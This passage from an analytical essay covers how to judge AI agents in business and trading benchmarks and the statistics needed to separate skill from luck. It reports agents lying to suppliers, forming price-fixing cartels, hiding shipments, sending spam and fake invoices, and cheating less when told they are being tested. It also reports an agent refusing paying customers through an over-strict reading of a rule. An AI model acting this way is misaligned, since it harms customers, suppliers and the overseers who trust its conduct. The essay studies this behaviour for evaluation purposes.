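In other runs, the cap cannot have caused the failure. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite once opened a file containing millions of records, saw the first 49 lines and a warning that there were more, and submitted 49 answers with about 4.95 million tokens left.

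A reference strategy can put a lower limit on choice loss even when the optimum is unknown, because the best permitted policy is at least as good as any permitted policy that has been tried. Sonthalia and colleagues wrote a simple script that used the same 5 million tokens to label randomly chosen records, then trained two small models on the labels. The better of the two beat 31 of the 60 agent runs, and both beat 21 of them. The comparison is not entirely fair to the agents, because the script labelled the records with GLM 5.3 Flash, while each agent could call only its own model. The script was therefore strictly a permitted policy for only one of the ten models.

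### Controlling a search budget during a run

Holding the mandate fixed and changing only how the agent spends its budget avoids this difficulty, since any improvement must then come from a smaller choice loss. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, which sets separate limits on tool calls and output tokens, makes a comparison of this kind. At each step, its controller decides whether the agent should search again, break the question into parts or answer. It gives each option a score of roughly this form:

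score = (expected progress + signs that the step suits the question − budget penalty) / cost.

The controller treats a negative numerator as zero. It penalizes searching and breaking up the question more heavily as either budget runs low. Fixed rules then adjust the scores, for instance to prevent an answer before the agent has enough evidence, and the agent must take the highest-scoring option. After the search, a second component corrects the form of some answers, such as a "yes" that should be a "no".

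The researchers compared the controlled agent with BAVT, which uses the same search procedure without the controller. They tested both with three language models, four sets of questions and four budgets, ranging from one tool call and 100 output tokens to three calls and 500 tokens. They scored each answer by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures its word overlap with the correct answer. Across the 48 combinations, the controlled agent scored 0.053 higher on average, with a 95% interval from 0.042 to 0.064.

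The budget penalty was the most important part of the controller. In one test with Qwen3-32B and the second-largest budget, removing it lowered the average F1 from 0.52 to 0.38, slightly below BAVT's 0.41. This system uses the budget in a calculation outside the language model, and the result determines what the model is told to do next. The program-repair agents received only the budget figure and had to work out how to act on it.

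Part of the gain may come from better compliance, because the test counts any answer that exceeds a budget as wrong. The comparison with BATS suggests that this can matter more when the budget is small. With Qwen3-32B, BATS averaged about 0.03 and the controlled agent 0.16 at the smallest budget, compared with 0.58 and 0.59 at the largest. Results with the larger Qwen3.5-122B were mixed, and BATS or BAVT did better than the controlled agent in several tests with larger budgets.

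Raising the budget is another way to check for choice loss. The best permitted policy can never do worse with more money or tokens, because it can leave the extra unspent. If an agent's score falls when its budget grows, its regret must have risen by at least as much. In one series of tests on the Bamboogle question set, the controlled agent scored 0.60 with two tool calls and 300 tokens, but 0.56 with three calls and 500 tokens. Unless the difference is due to chance, the agent used the larger budget less well. An evaluator can conclude this without knowing the best possible score under either budget.

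## What does profit show when nobody knows the best policy?

Some of the work that principals most want to delegate is too complicated for any solver. A shopkeeper, for example, picks suppliers, products and prices for months, and each choice affects the later ones. Nobody can list the permitted policies for such a job or find the best one, so evaluators usually let the agent run the business and count the money at the end.

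The best-known test of this kind is Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which an agent gets $500 and one vending machine in San Francisco, and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. The agent looks for suppliers on the internet, orders by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, deliveries run late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

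The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock doesn't count. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. An agent that did nothing would use up its $500 in 250 days and score zero.

GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench in September 2026, when Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three new models. Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it by mid-November, according to 新智元's Chinese news report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The table shows selected average final balances.

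| Model | Average final balance | Behind the leader by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | $0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $969 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $2,056 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $5,302 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $5,947 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | $6,856 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $7,249 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | $8,960 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | $11,062 |

Each average covers only five or six runs, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

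The balances leave out the cost of running the model. A simulated year costs $810 in usage fees with Astra, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. If the machine's earnings were real and the principal had to pay those fees, Astra would net $14,705 and Sol $14,324. Astra's lead would shrink from $1,087 to $381. A principal with many machines to run and a fixed sum to spend on AI might well prefer Sol.

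### The $63,000 yardstick

A balance of $15,515 is hard to judge without a comparison. Andon Labs offers a reference strategy that would end with roughly $63,000. They assume that the agent stocks the most profitable products that language models found in early runs, talks suppliers down to half price, and needs about two months of sales data to work out the best way to stock the machine. After that, it makes $206 a day for 302 days, which comes to $62,212, or $62,712 with the original $500.

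Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the leaderboard, treats $63,000 as what a strong human strategy could earn, and infers that even top models "capture only a small fraction of skilled-human performance". Astra's share would be about 25%. But the $63,000 was calculated, and no person earned it by playing the game.

Andon Labs uses $63,000 as an estimate of what a good strategy would make, not the maximum, and set no ceiling on the score. An agent could in principle sell things worth far more than snacks, or persuade suppliers, which are also language models, to give their stock away. A quarter of $63,000 could therefore be much less than a quarter of what the best permitted policy would make.

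Subtracting instead of dividing gives Astra a shortfall of about $47,500. This would be a lower limit on its regret if some permitted policy averaged $63,000, but nobody has shown that an agent can get every product at half price for ten months in Vending-Bench 2.

That assumption greatly affects the scores. Suppose a product sells for $6 and its supplier first asks $4. The agent makes $2 on each sale if it pays the asking price and $4 if it pays half that. If all the products were like this and no supplier gave a discount, the reference strategy would end the year with about $31,600 instead of $62,700, and Astra's share would rise to 49% without Astra doing anything differently. The models' ranking would stay the same because all their scores are divided by the same figure. The reference strategy is useful as a sign that scores could be much higher, but it doesn't show how much higher.

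### Different mistakes, same profit

According to Andon Labs, the top models have two things in common. They keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, and they get goods at good prices, either by persistent negotiation or by finding better suppliers. An agent can have one of these strengths without the other, and its final balance won't reveal which. In this invented example, four agents sell one kind of drink and face the same customers:

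| Agent | Pays per can | Charges | Cans sold per day | Days it keeps trading | Profit before fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys badly | $1.35 | $2.50 | 20 | 365 | $8,395 |
| Charges too much | $1.00 | $3.30 | 10 | 365 | $8,395 |
| Stops early | $1.00 | $2.50 | 20 | 280 | $8,400 |
| Avoids all three mistakes | $1.00 | $2.50 | 20 | 365 | $10,950 |

The first three agents finish within $5 of each other, but a developer would have to fix something different in each. Better negotiation would not help the second agent, which already buys at the lowest price. Luck also makes profit harder to interpret, because a late delivery or a bankrupt supplier can leave an agent's machine empty even if the agent planned well.

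An evaluator with access to the simulator can measure the effect of some mistakes separately. The second agent makes $23 a day and would make $30 if it charged $2.50, so its pricing mistake costs $7 a day. The evaluator needs only the rule that connects price to sales to work this out. It is much harder to say what the first agent should have paid, because that depends on which suppliers it could have found and how they would have answered emails it never sent.

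### Profits from lying

An agent can get lower prices by lying. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda to a supplier that had refused its request for $1.00. On day 6, it told a competing supplier that it was currently paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. If we assume, for illustration, sales of 20 sodas a day for the remaining 359 days, saving $0.35 on each would be worth $2,513, more than a quarter of Opus 5.5's average final balance. The score would count this money the same as money earned by finding an honest bargain.

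Because models also misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context (the text it could see when it wrote the email) or its reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. Opus 5.5 met this standard again on day 200 of another run. It multiplied one distributor's real prices by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were the prices it had been paying. It also said it had traded with the distributor for "months", when it had done so for three weeks.

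Grok 4.7 asked one wholesaler to match $2.45 for a product priced at $2.55, and two steps later told another supplier it was already getting $2.45. It also wrote a standing rule in its notes to keep quiet about duplicate shipments. It refused most customer refunds. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs saw lie to suppliers. It also kept goods nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

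Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes deceptive behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, better behaviour in Opus 4.8, and worse behaviour again in Fable 5. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Opus 5 then set a record of $11,182 while making up supplier bids.

GPT-5.5 quoted accurate prices, and GPT-6 Astra never lied and made more money than any model that did. So an agent doesn't need to deceive suppliers to do well in this simulation. But Astra may simply be better at everything else, and Opus 5.5 or Sol might have earned less if they had been honest. One could test this by running the same model with and without a filter that blocks false claims about prices, then comparing the balances.

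The profit from lying also depends on how gullible the simulated suppliers are. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) criticises Vending-Bench on this point, because a supplier played by a language model can reward promises that a real supplier would not believe.

The agents are told that they will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". A principal who objects to deceiving suppliers could forbid it, and each lie would then breach the mandate. If the mandate allows lying, a lie counts in the agent's favour unless the evaluator includes the principal's dislike of it in the value of the outcome. Either way, somebody has to read the emails to find the lies.

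Misconduct can also involve competitors. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can trade or cooperate, but each gets its own score. Futurism reported in February 2026 that a Claude model had organised a price-fixing cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and had steered competitors towards expensive suppliers. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

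In four Arena games among the three newest models, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. All three made less than they did in the solo test, where Grok was $1,302 ahead of Opus; in Arena it was $164 behind. With only four games, the reversal may well be noise, but an Arena balance also depends on the opponents. A price that earns a good profit when the other agents form a cartel could sell almost nothing if one of them undercuts it.

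### An agent that recognises the test

Claude Fable 5.2 knew that it was in a simulation. 新智元, reporting a post by Andon Labs, writes that the model remembered the benchmark's paper, including that every product has a price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price), a reference price and a base level of sales. When a supplier went out of business, Fable thought it was a set-up. It treated customer complaints as test questions and suspected that the companies it dealt with were fake.

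Fable ordered in small quantities, so it missed wholesale prices. It also bargained weakly and paid about 40% more for the same goods. It came twelfth. Andon Labs thinks its reluctance to take risks only partly explains the poor result, and the report also mentions a weak memory. The suspicion can't have been too damaging, since Fable 5.2 still made $4,206 more than Fable 5.1.

Small orders can be sensible for an agent that expects tricks. Suppose the same goods cost $500 as one large order paid in advance, or $700 in small, safe orders. If the supplier disappears with the $500, the agent has to buy the goods again for $700. If the probability of losing the order is p, the large order costs 500 + 700p dollars on average, so it is cheaper only when p is below 2/7, or about 29%. An agent that thinks it is in a test full of dishonest suppliers might put p above that, and it would be partly right,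 because the test does contain some. The evaluator wants to know whether the agent would place larger orders in a real business, where it would presumably expect fewer traps.

Recognising the test could also raise a score. An agent that remembers how the simulator calculates sales knows which price experiments are worth running, and a real shopkeeper doesn't have that knowledge. The final balance reflects both effects, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

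Experiments outside business show that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its conduct. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the researcher peralice took a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut and added one line at the start saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed (57% to 53%). Peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days and covered one task, very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had an exploitable flaw, so it does not behave well whenever it is being scored.

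For the related model Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that awareness of being tested was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Andon Labs could measure this for Vending-Bench by running the same model with and without a sentence that calls the business a test. It would need an irrelevant sentence as a control, like the one in the program-repair experiment by Nabi and colleagues. It could also change the names, products and sales rules so that a model couldn't rely on its memory of the Vending-Bench paper.

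### Real customers and real losses

One way to avoid a recognisable simulation is to let agents do business with the public. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up their own businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business, and ran them for 77 hours. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments and a website. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required each business to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something customers could not get just by asking a chatbot.

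All 15 businesses lost money. The ranking used average profit, so the model with the smallest average loss came first. The last column below estimates each model's spending by adding its revenue to its losses.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Average spending per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $342 |
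| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $282 |

GPT-6.2 Astra won without selling anything. One of its businesses, Exhibit Volume, lost only $18, while Fable's business Santa Picked Up lost $177 even though it made four sales. Astra spent an average of $65 per business on advertising, and one of its businesses lost $254, so Andon Labs' remark that it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy" is not quite accurate. An agent that left all its money in the bank would have made a profit of zero and beaten every business in the test.

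Doing nothing is therefore a useful reference strategy here, and its value is indisputable, unlike that of the $63,000 plan. If the rules allowed doing nothing, each model's regret is at least its expected loss, which the averages in the table roughly estimate. In Vending-Bench, doing nothing loses money because of the daily fee, but these businesses could avoid nearly all costs by not trading.

Whether Astra's caution was good judgement depends on whether anyone could have made a profit under these conditions. If every possible business would have lost money over 77 hours, spending as little as possible was right, and Astra deserved to win. If a profitable business was available, all three models missed it, and the ranking shows only which one lost least. The results don't show which is true. Astra also came first despite at least one clear mistake. It read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly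 that it turned away paying customers, including one who wanted a Santa actor who was available in time.

The result also depends heavily on how well Fable's advertising worked. All 12 sales in the test came through Google Ads, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought about 26 sales instead of 11. If the extra sales had the same average price and cost nothing to deliver, Fable's average loss would have been about $14 and it would have won easily. The advertising was risky, but a somewhat better sales page could have brought in nearly enough to pay for it.

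Profit measured at 77 hours leaves out anything a business earns later. An agent that spends $200 on advertising may learn which customers are worth reaching, or end up with a working website and a few satisfied buyers. Fable lost about $113 more per business than Astra. If each of its businesses was worth more than that amount above Astra's when the test ended, Fable created more value for its principal even though it came second. Nobody valued the businesses at the end, and some were probably worth nothing.

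To show whether Astra can identify when to trade, the test would need a mix like the one in *EcoAgent-Bench*, with some businesses that a competent owner could run at a profit and others that should never open. More runs under the same conditions would not settle the question.

The accounts also show little about conduct. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date. Neon finished tasks that the other two passed to a human, so its independence and dishonesty may both have come from a willingness to keep going.

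A cruder test shows how poorly profit can reflect what an agent did. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven models $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had any revenue. Muse had slept for over 40 hours straight. Grok 4.5 had collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an internet forum and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 had sent strangers invoices for over $12,000 for work it never did. Judged by profit, Muse probably looks no worse than the others. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices at once, but if one stranger had paid a large one first, Qwen would have ranked first by profit.

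The $300 budgets hardly mattered. Together, the seven agents spent about $360 of their $2,100 on real transactions. Running the models cost about $2,800, which the budgets did not cover. Make Me a Million-Bench also leaves computing costs out of its losses, so a business with a reported loss of $18 may have cost its owner much more.

### A company with 26 kinds of customer

*CEO-BENCH* gives an agent a wider range of decisions than running a vending machine does. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription, for 500 simulated days. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it has at the end. If the cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops. The agent has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, advertising, research, customer support and negotiating with large customers. It can also write programs to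 analyse a database of 19 tables.

The simulated customers fall into 26 groups, and each customer has a hidden minimum quality they will accept at each price. They subscribe if the product exceeds that minimum, and may cancel when no plan is good enough any more. The agent can't see these preferences, so it must infer them from cancellations, support requests and simulated social media, or pay for market research. Chen and colleagues use explicit rules like these for almost everything in the simulation, so an agent can't get a better result through persuasion, as it might with a supplier played by a language model.

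The rules connect decisions that look separate. The expected number of potential customers from a group is the combined effect of advertising and word of mouth, multiplied by several factors, including the company's reputation with that group and how much of the market is left. If reputation and the remaining market both fall by 20%, the same advertising brings in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% as many people. An evaluator who looked only at the advertising decision might blame it for damage that poor customer support had done weeks earlier. Some spending also helps competitors, who catch up faster when the company improves its product for everyone than when it does so for one group of customers.

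Chen and colleagues ran each model three times. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished above $1 million in their best runs, and even these did not profit consistently. Many of the other agents went bankrupt. As with the real businesses, most models would have done better to keep their starting money, if leaving the company idle cost little.

No model reached the score of a simple program that follows fixed rules. That score is a stronger reference point than the $63,000 in Vending-Bench 2, because the program got it by playing the game. A model's regret is at least the gap between the program's average score and the model's, as long as the program is a permitted policy that uses only information an agent could find out. If its designers chose the rules using what they knew about the customers' hidden preferences, the program had an advantage no agent could match, and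 part of the gap is due to that knowledge.

The final cash figure again doesn't show how differently the models ran the company. Opus 4.8 explored widely at first and became passive once it had built up a reserve. It won more customers than Fable 5 early on, then dropped to none partway through. Fable 5 kept a smaller customer base throughout and was still adjusting its strategy late in the run. Opus 4.7 began cutting costs and saving cash much earlier.

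Finding out which of these decisions mattered would take further runs. The simulator would help because different parts of it draw their random numbers separately. With the same starting seed, for example, market research uncovers new customer groups in the same order whatever the agent does elsewhere. An evaluator could therefore replay Opus 4.8's decisions up to the point where it became passive, have it keep adjusting its strategy from there, and see whether the customers stayed.

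## How much evidence separates good judgement from luck?

Two runs of the same agent in the same business simulation can end with very different balances. Suppliers fail at different times, the weather changes, and a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it makes different choices. Before comparing two agents, an evaluator can work out how many runs the comparison needs to tell a real difference from this noise.

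Let σ be the standard deviation of the final balance across runs of one agent, a measure of how far runs typically land from their average. Let Δ be the true difference between the two agents' expected balances. Suppose the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the "power" of the test). Each agent then needs about

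n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

runs. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. The 2 is there because both averages are uncertain.

If final balances have a standard deviation of $2,000, an evaluator needs about 63 runs per model for an 80% chance of detecting a $1,000 difference between two models, and about 250 for a $500 difference. Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a year of running a vending machine, usually runs each model five or six times. With five runs each, an evaluator would detect a true $1,000 difference only about 12% of the time, and the worse model would have the higher average about 21% of the time. The true difference would have to be about $3,500 for five runs to give an 80% chance of detecting it.

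Checking a lead of $1,087 with 63 runs each of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol would cost about $57,600 at the usage fees that Andon Labs reports.

Agents that do many short tasks need fewer runs, because each run's score is already an average. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software bugs. The gap between the best and worst runs of an identical setup ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the formula requires nine runs per agent to detect a 2-point difference. Setting the model's "temperature" to zero, which in theory makes it always choose its likeliest next word, did not remove the variation.

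Published improvements are often too small to distinguish from luck with the number of runs used. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) collected the margins reported in nine papers on methods that automatically improve an agent's software. The median margin was 3.4 points, and detecting it takes between 5 and 23 runs per method, depending on the benchmark. A quarter of the margins were 1.2 points or less, and detecting a margin that small takes at least 33 runs on the steadiest benchmark and 181 on the noisiest.

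A Vending-Bench run contains thousands of messages but counts as one observation. Finding a good supplier in the first week can raise profits all year, so the 365 daily results are far from independent.

### Reading the Vending-Bench 2 error figures

The Andon Labs leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 at $11,182 ± $2,094 and Claude Opus 4.7 at $10,937 ± $1,181, each averaged over five runs. The table does not label the plus-or-minus figures. They could be standard deviations, which describe the spread of single runs, or standard errors, which describe the uncertainty of the average and, with five runs, equal the standard deviation divided by √5. They are probably standard errors, because Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a test of drawing floor plans from photographs, labels its error bars that way.

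Whether the figures are standard errors or standard deviations, these runs give no reason to think that Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.7 at running the business. If they are standard errors, the standard error of the difference is √(2,094² + 1,181²) = $2,404, about ten times the $245 gap between the models. If they are standard deviations, it is $1,075, still more than four times the gap.

GPT-6 Astra ($15,515 ± $1,074) leads Opus 5 by $4,333. The ± figures are unlabelled, and the lead is 1.8 standard errors if they are standard errors or 4.1 if they are standard deviations. With only five runs per model, a difference has to reach about 2.4 standard errors to pass the usual 5% test, so Astra's lead passes only if the ± figures are standard deviations.

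Readers tend to assume that error bars almost certainly contain the true value. Arawjo points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that a range of one standard error on each side captures it only about 68% of the time. He recommends showing 95% intervals, which are roughly twice as wide. With five runs, a 95% interval should extend about 2.8 standard errors on each side rather than two, if the balances follow a bell curve.

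The figures also give a rough check on the assumed standard deviation of $2,000. A typical value among the top ten models is $1,300. If that is a standard deviation, detecting a $1,000 difference takes about 27 runs per model. If it is a standard error, single runs have a standard deviation of about $2,900, and detecting the same difference takes about 133 runs per model.

Long leaderboards add another source of luck. Suppose 20 models are equally good and each makes five runs, with results that have a standard deviation of $2,000. The highest of the 20 averages will be about $1,670 too high because it was picked for being the highest. An evaluator can remove this bias by running the apparent winner again and counting only the new runs.

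### Sixteen years to recognise a good investor

Investors have had this problem for much longer. A pension fund gives money to a manager under a mandate that sets what the manager may hold and how far the portfolio may depart from a benchmark, such as the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Many mandates also forbid bets on falling prices. The fund must then judge the manager's skill from the returns.

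The usual measure is the information ratio:

information ratio = average return above the benchmark / standard deviation of that excess return.

If a manager beats the benchmark by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and that margin has a standard deviation of 4 points, the ratio of the average to the standard deviation is 0.5. The benchmark is a reference strategy because the fund could have bought the index instead.

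To test whether the excess return could be luck, the fund divides the average excess return by its standard error, which gives a t-statistic. The usual threshold for ruling out chance is 2. After T years the expected t-statistic is roughly the information ratio times √T, so a manager with a ratio of 0.5 needs (2/0.5)² = 16 years to reach an expected value of 2. A manager whose true ratio is 0.5 still has only about an even chance of passing after 16 years, because luck moves the measured figure up or down. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 31 years. About 23 of every 1,000 managers with no skill at all will also have a t-statistic above 2.

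Richard Grinold's "fundamental law of active management", published in 1989, explains where a high ratio comes from:

information ratio ≈ IC × √breadth.

The information coefficient (IC) is the correlation between the manager's forecasts and the outcomes. Breadth is the number of independent forecasts per year. An IC of 0.05 over 100 forecasts gives an information ratio of 0.5, and so does an IC of 0.1 over 25. Skill therefore shows sooner in an agent that makes many separate decisions than in one that makes a few large ones. But the forecasts have to be independent, so buying ten chip makers on one hunch about chips is closer to one forecast than to ten.

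The law assumes that the manager can act freely on every forecast. Roger Clarke, Harindra de Silva and Steven Thorley dropped this assumption in 2002 by multiplying the right-hand side by a transfer coefficient, which is the correlation between the manager's risk-adjusted forecasts and risk-adjusted positions. It is 1 when positions follow the forecasts exactly, and falls as the mandate's limits prevent them from doing so.

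Suppose four stocks, A to D, are equally risky and move independently. A manager forecasts their returns relative to the benchmark as +2, +1, −1 and −2 points. Acting freely on forecasts of this quality would give an information ratio of 0.5. But the mandate requires the manager to hold exactly the benchmark's share of D. The table shows each portfolio's holdings in percentage points above or below the benchmark's share.

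| Portfolio | A | B | C | D | Transfer coefficient | Information ratio | Years to a t-statistic of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | +20 | +10 | −10 | −20 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 16 |
| Best under the mandate | +16 | +4 | −20 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 34 |
| Sells B and C equally to buy A | +16 | −8 | −8 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 60 |

The drop from 0.50 to 0.34 is a mandate loss, which the best manager would also suffer. The further drop to 0.26 is a choice loss, because the manager sold B despite a good forecast for it. A transfer coefficient computed from a manager's actual holdings combines the two losses. To separate them, the evaluator must also compute the best portfolio the mandate permits, given the same forecasts.

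Tight limits also make skill harder to detect. Someone using the third portfolio has the same forecasting ability as someone using the first, but would need 60 years instead of 16 to show it.

### Can language models beat the market?

Most trading tests of language models last from a few days to a year. By the same arithmetic, a one-year test will usually reach a t-statistic of 2 only if the true information ratio is about 2, which would be extraordinary for a human manager.

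*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) reports the newest large test, *rta-bench-1*, which covers three periods of the US stock market. Agents started with $100,000. Every five trading days they chose up to ten stocks to hold from a list of 56 large companies, and they could not bet on falling prices. Wang compared them with SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. SPY gained 12.1% between January and November 2026, lost 18.6% in 2022 and gained 17.2% in 2020.

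Six models traded stocks in 91 runs. Wang split each return into a part explained by the market and by investment styles, such as buying fast-growing companies, and a remainder called alpha, which would reflect skill at picking stocks. None of the alphas was statistically significant, and in half the runs the market and these styles explained at least 78% of what the agent earned. A simple trend-following rule earned more than every agent.

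Each period lasts only about a year, so the missing alpha doesn't rule out modest skill. To use the many decisions in each run instead of one final return, Wang also compared each decision with the same decision applied to a random stock from the same sector on the same day. The agents' decisions had an average percentile rank of 54, where no skill gives 50, and Wang judged them no better than chance. The five models that regularly traded favoured stocks with the most positive news, but the news score had a correlation of only 0.004 with the next five days' returns relative to SPY. Even if all of the roughly 2,800 stock-and-week combinations in a year were independent, that correlation would give an information ratio of about 0.2.

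The choice of benchmark can make an agent look skilled when it isn't. Buying equal amounts of all 56 companies would have returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for SPY, because the list consists of companies that are large today. An agent picking at random from that list would, on average, have beaten SPY by a wide margin.

Leaked future information can also make a losing rule look profitable. Wang tested a rule that buys a stock after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. When the test matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule gained 0.32% per trade, because it could use evening headlines to trade at that afternoon's price. When the rule could see each headline only after it was published, it lost 0.067% per trade.

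Models also memorise past outcomes during training. Given no data, GPT-5.6 Luna produced guesses of how stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022 that had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For dates after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.55.

These traps force designers into a trade-off. Wang describes two earlier benchmarks. StockBench uses only months after the models' training data ends, so it has a short sample from one market. FINSABER covers two decades and more than 100 stocks and funds, but the models' training data includes information about those years. Live trading avoids both leaks and memorised data, but nobody can test a new model on the same days.

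A very small test can produce a misleading ranking. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) replayed four prediction markets from January 2026, on subjects including football and New York's temperature. A small language model lost 2.77%, an agent trading at random lost 0.13%, and a simple rule that bets on prices returning to normal gained 1.67%. About 96% of the rule's profit came from one market, and neither its gain nor the model's loss is statistically distinguishable from zero. The random agent ranked above the model because it traded only 83 contracts, compared with the model's 2,077, and it lost slightly more per contract.

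Adding agents does not make up for a short test if they all trade in the same market at the same time. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 user-funded accounts, all run by the model Qwen3-235B, that traded 12 cryptocurrency tokens with real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. A later group traded cryptocurrency contracts from June to August, mostly with simulated money at live prices. Neither group showed any ability to predict which way prices would move, and the later one lost money and trailed a benchmark of comparable retail traders. Averaging over the 3,505 accounts reduces the effect of randomness in each agent's choices, but their results all depend on the same three weeks of prices.

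One of Wang's results, on whether the model follows instructions, does exceed chance. Adding a prompt rule that asked for 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets cut the share of its portfolio that GPT-5.6 Luna held in stocks by an average of 30.3 percentage points, and the share fell in all six pairs of runs. If the rule had no effect, the chance of a fall in all six would be 1 in 64. Six pairs were enough to detect the effect because it was large and each pair differed only in the rule.

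### Giving rivals the same luck

In a simulation, an evaluator can also pair two agents by running both with the same seed, the starting number that determines the simulator's sequence of random events. Both agents then face the same weather and supplier failures, so much of this luck cancels when the evaluator subtracts one agent's balance from the other's.

The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the two agents' balances across seeds. Pairing multiplies the number of runs by (1 − ρ):

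n ≈ 15.7 × (1 − ρ) × (σ/Δ)².

In the example that needed 63 runs per model, a correlation of 0.5 between paired outcomes reduces that to about 32, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 13. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) found this benefit in an economic simulation when outcomes were positively correlated. Pairing doesn't help when outcomes are uncorrelated, and it would make the comparison noisier if they were negatively correlated, for instance if cold weather helped an agent that sells coffee and hurt one that sells ice cream.

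Agents tested with the same random seed can still face different events. If a simulator uses one sequence of random numbers for everything, and one agent sends an extra email that uses up a number, every later event changes for that agent alone. To prevent this, designers can give weather, customers and suppliers separate sequences, as *CEO-BENCH* does for the parts of its software company.

Suppliers played by language models add another source of luck, because their replies can vary even when everything else is the same. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), fixed rules decide every price, concession and acceptance, and a language model only puts the decisions into words. Customer demand also follows a fixed model. This removes most of the luck between rivals, but an agent whose habits happen to suit that demand model will win every time. More runs won't reveal that luck, so the test needs several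 versions of the market.

*How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) tested twelve trading policies on identical simulated prices under six sets of assumptions about when and at what cost their orders went through. Since the prices were the same each time, any change in the ranking had to come from those assumptions or from randomness in the policies themselves.

### Subtracting the luck

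The poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) shows how to estimate the effect of each lucky or unlucky event and subtract it from the score, even when nobody can replay the same events.

The same idea works in a business simulation. Suppose an agent orders stock from a supplier that fails to deliver 20% of the time. Runs with a delivery end with $5,100 and runs without one end with $3,200, so the true average is $4,720. Before seeing these results, the evaluator guesses that a run will be worth $5,000 after a delivery and $3,000 after a failure. The guessed average is 0.8 × 5,000 + 0.2 × 3,000 = $4,600. For each run, the correction is

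guessed average before the event − guessed value after what actually happened.

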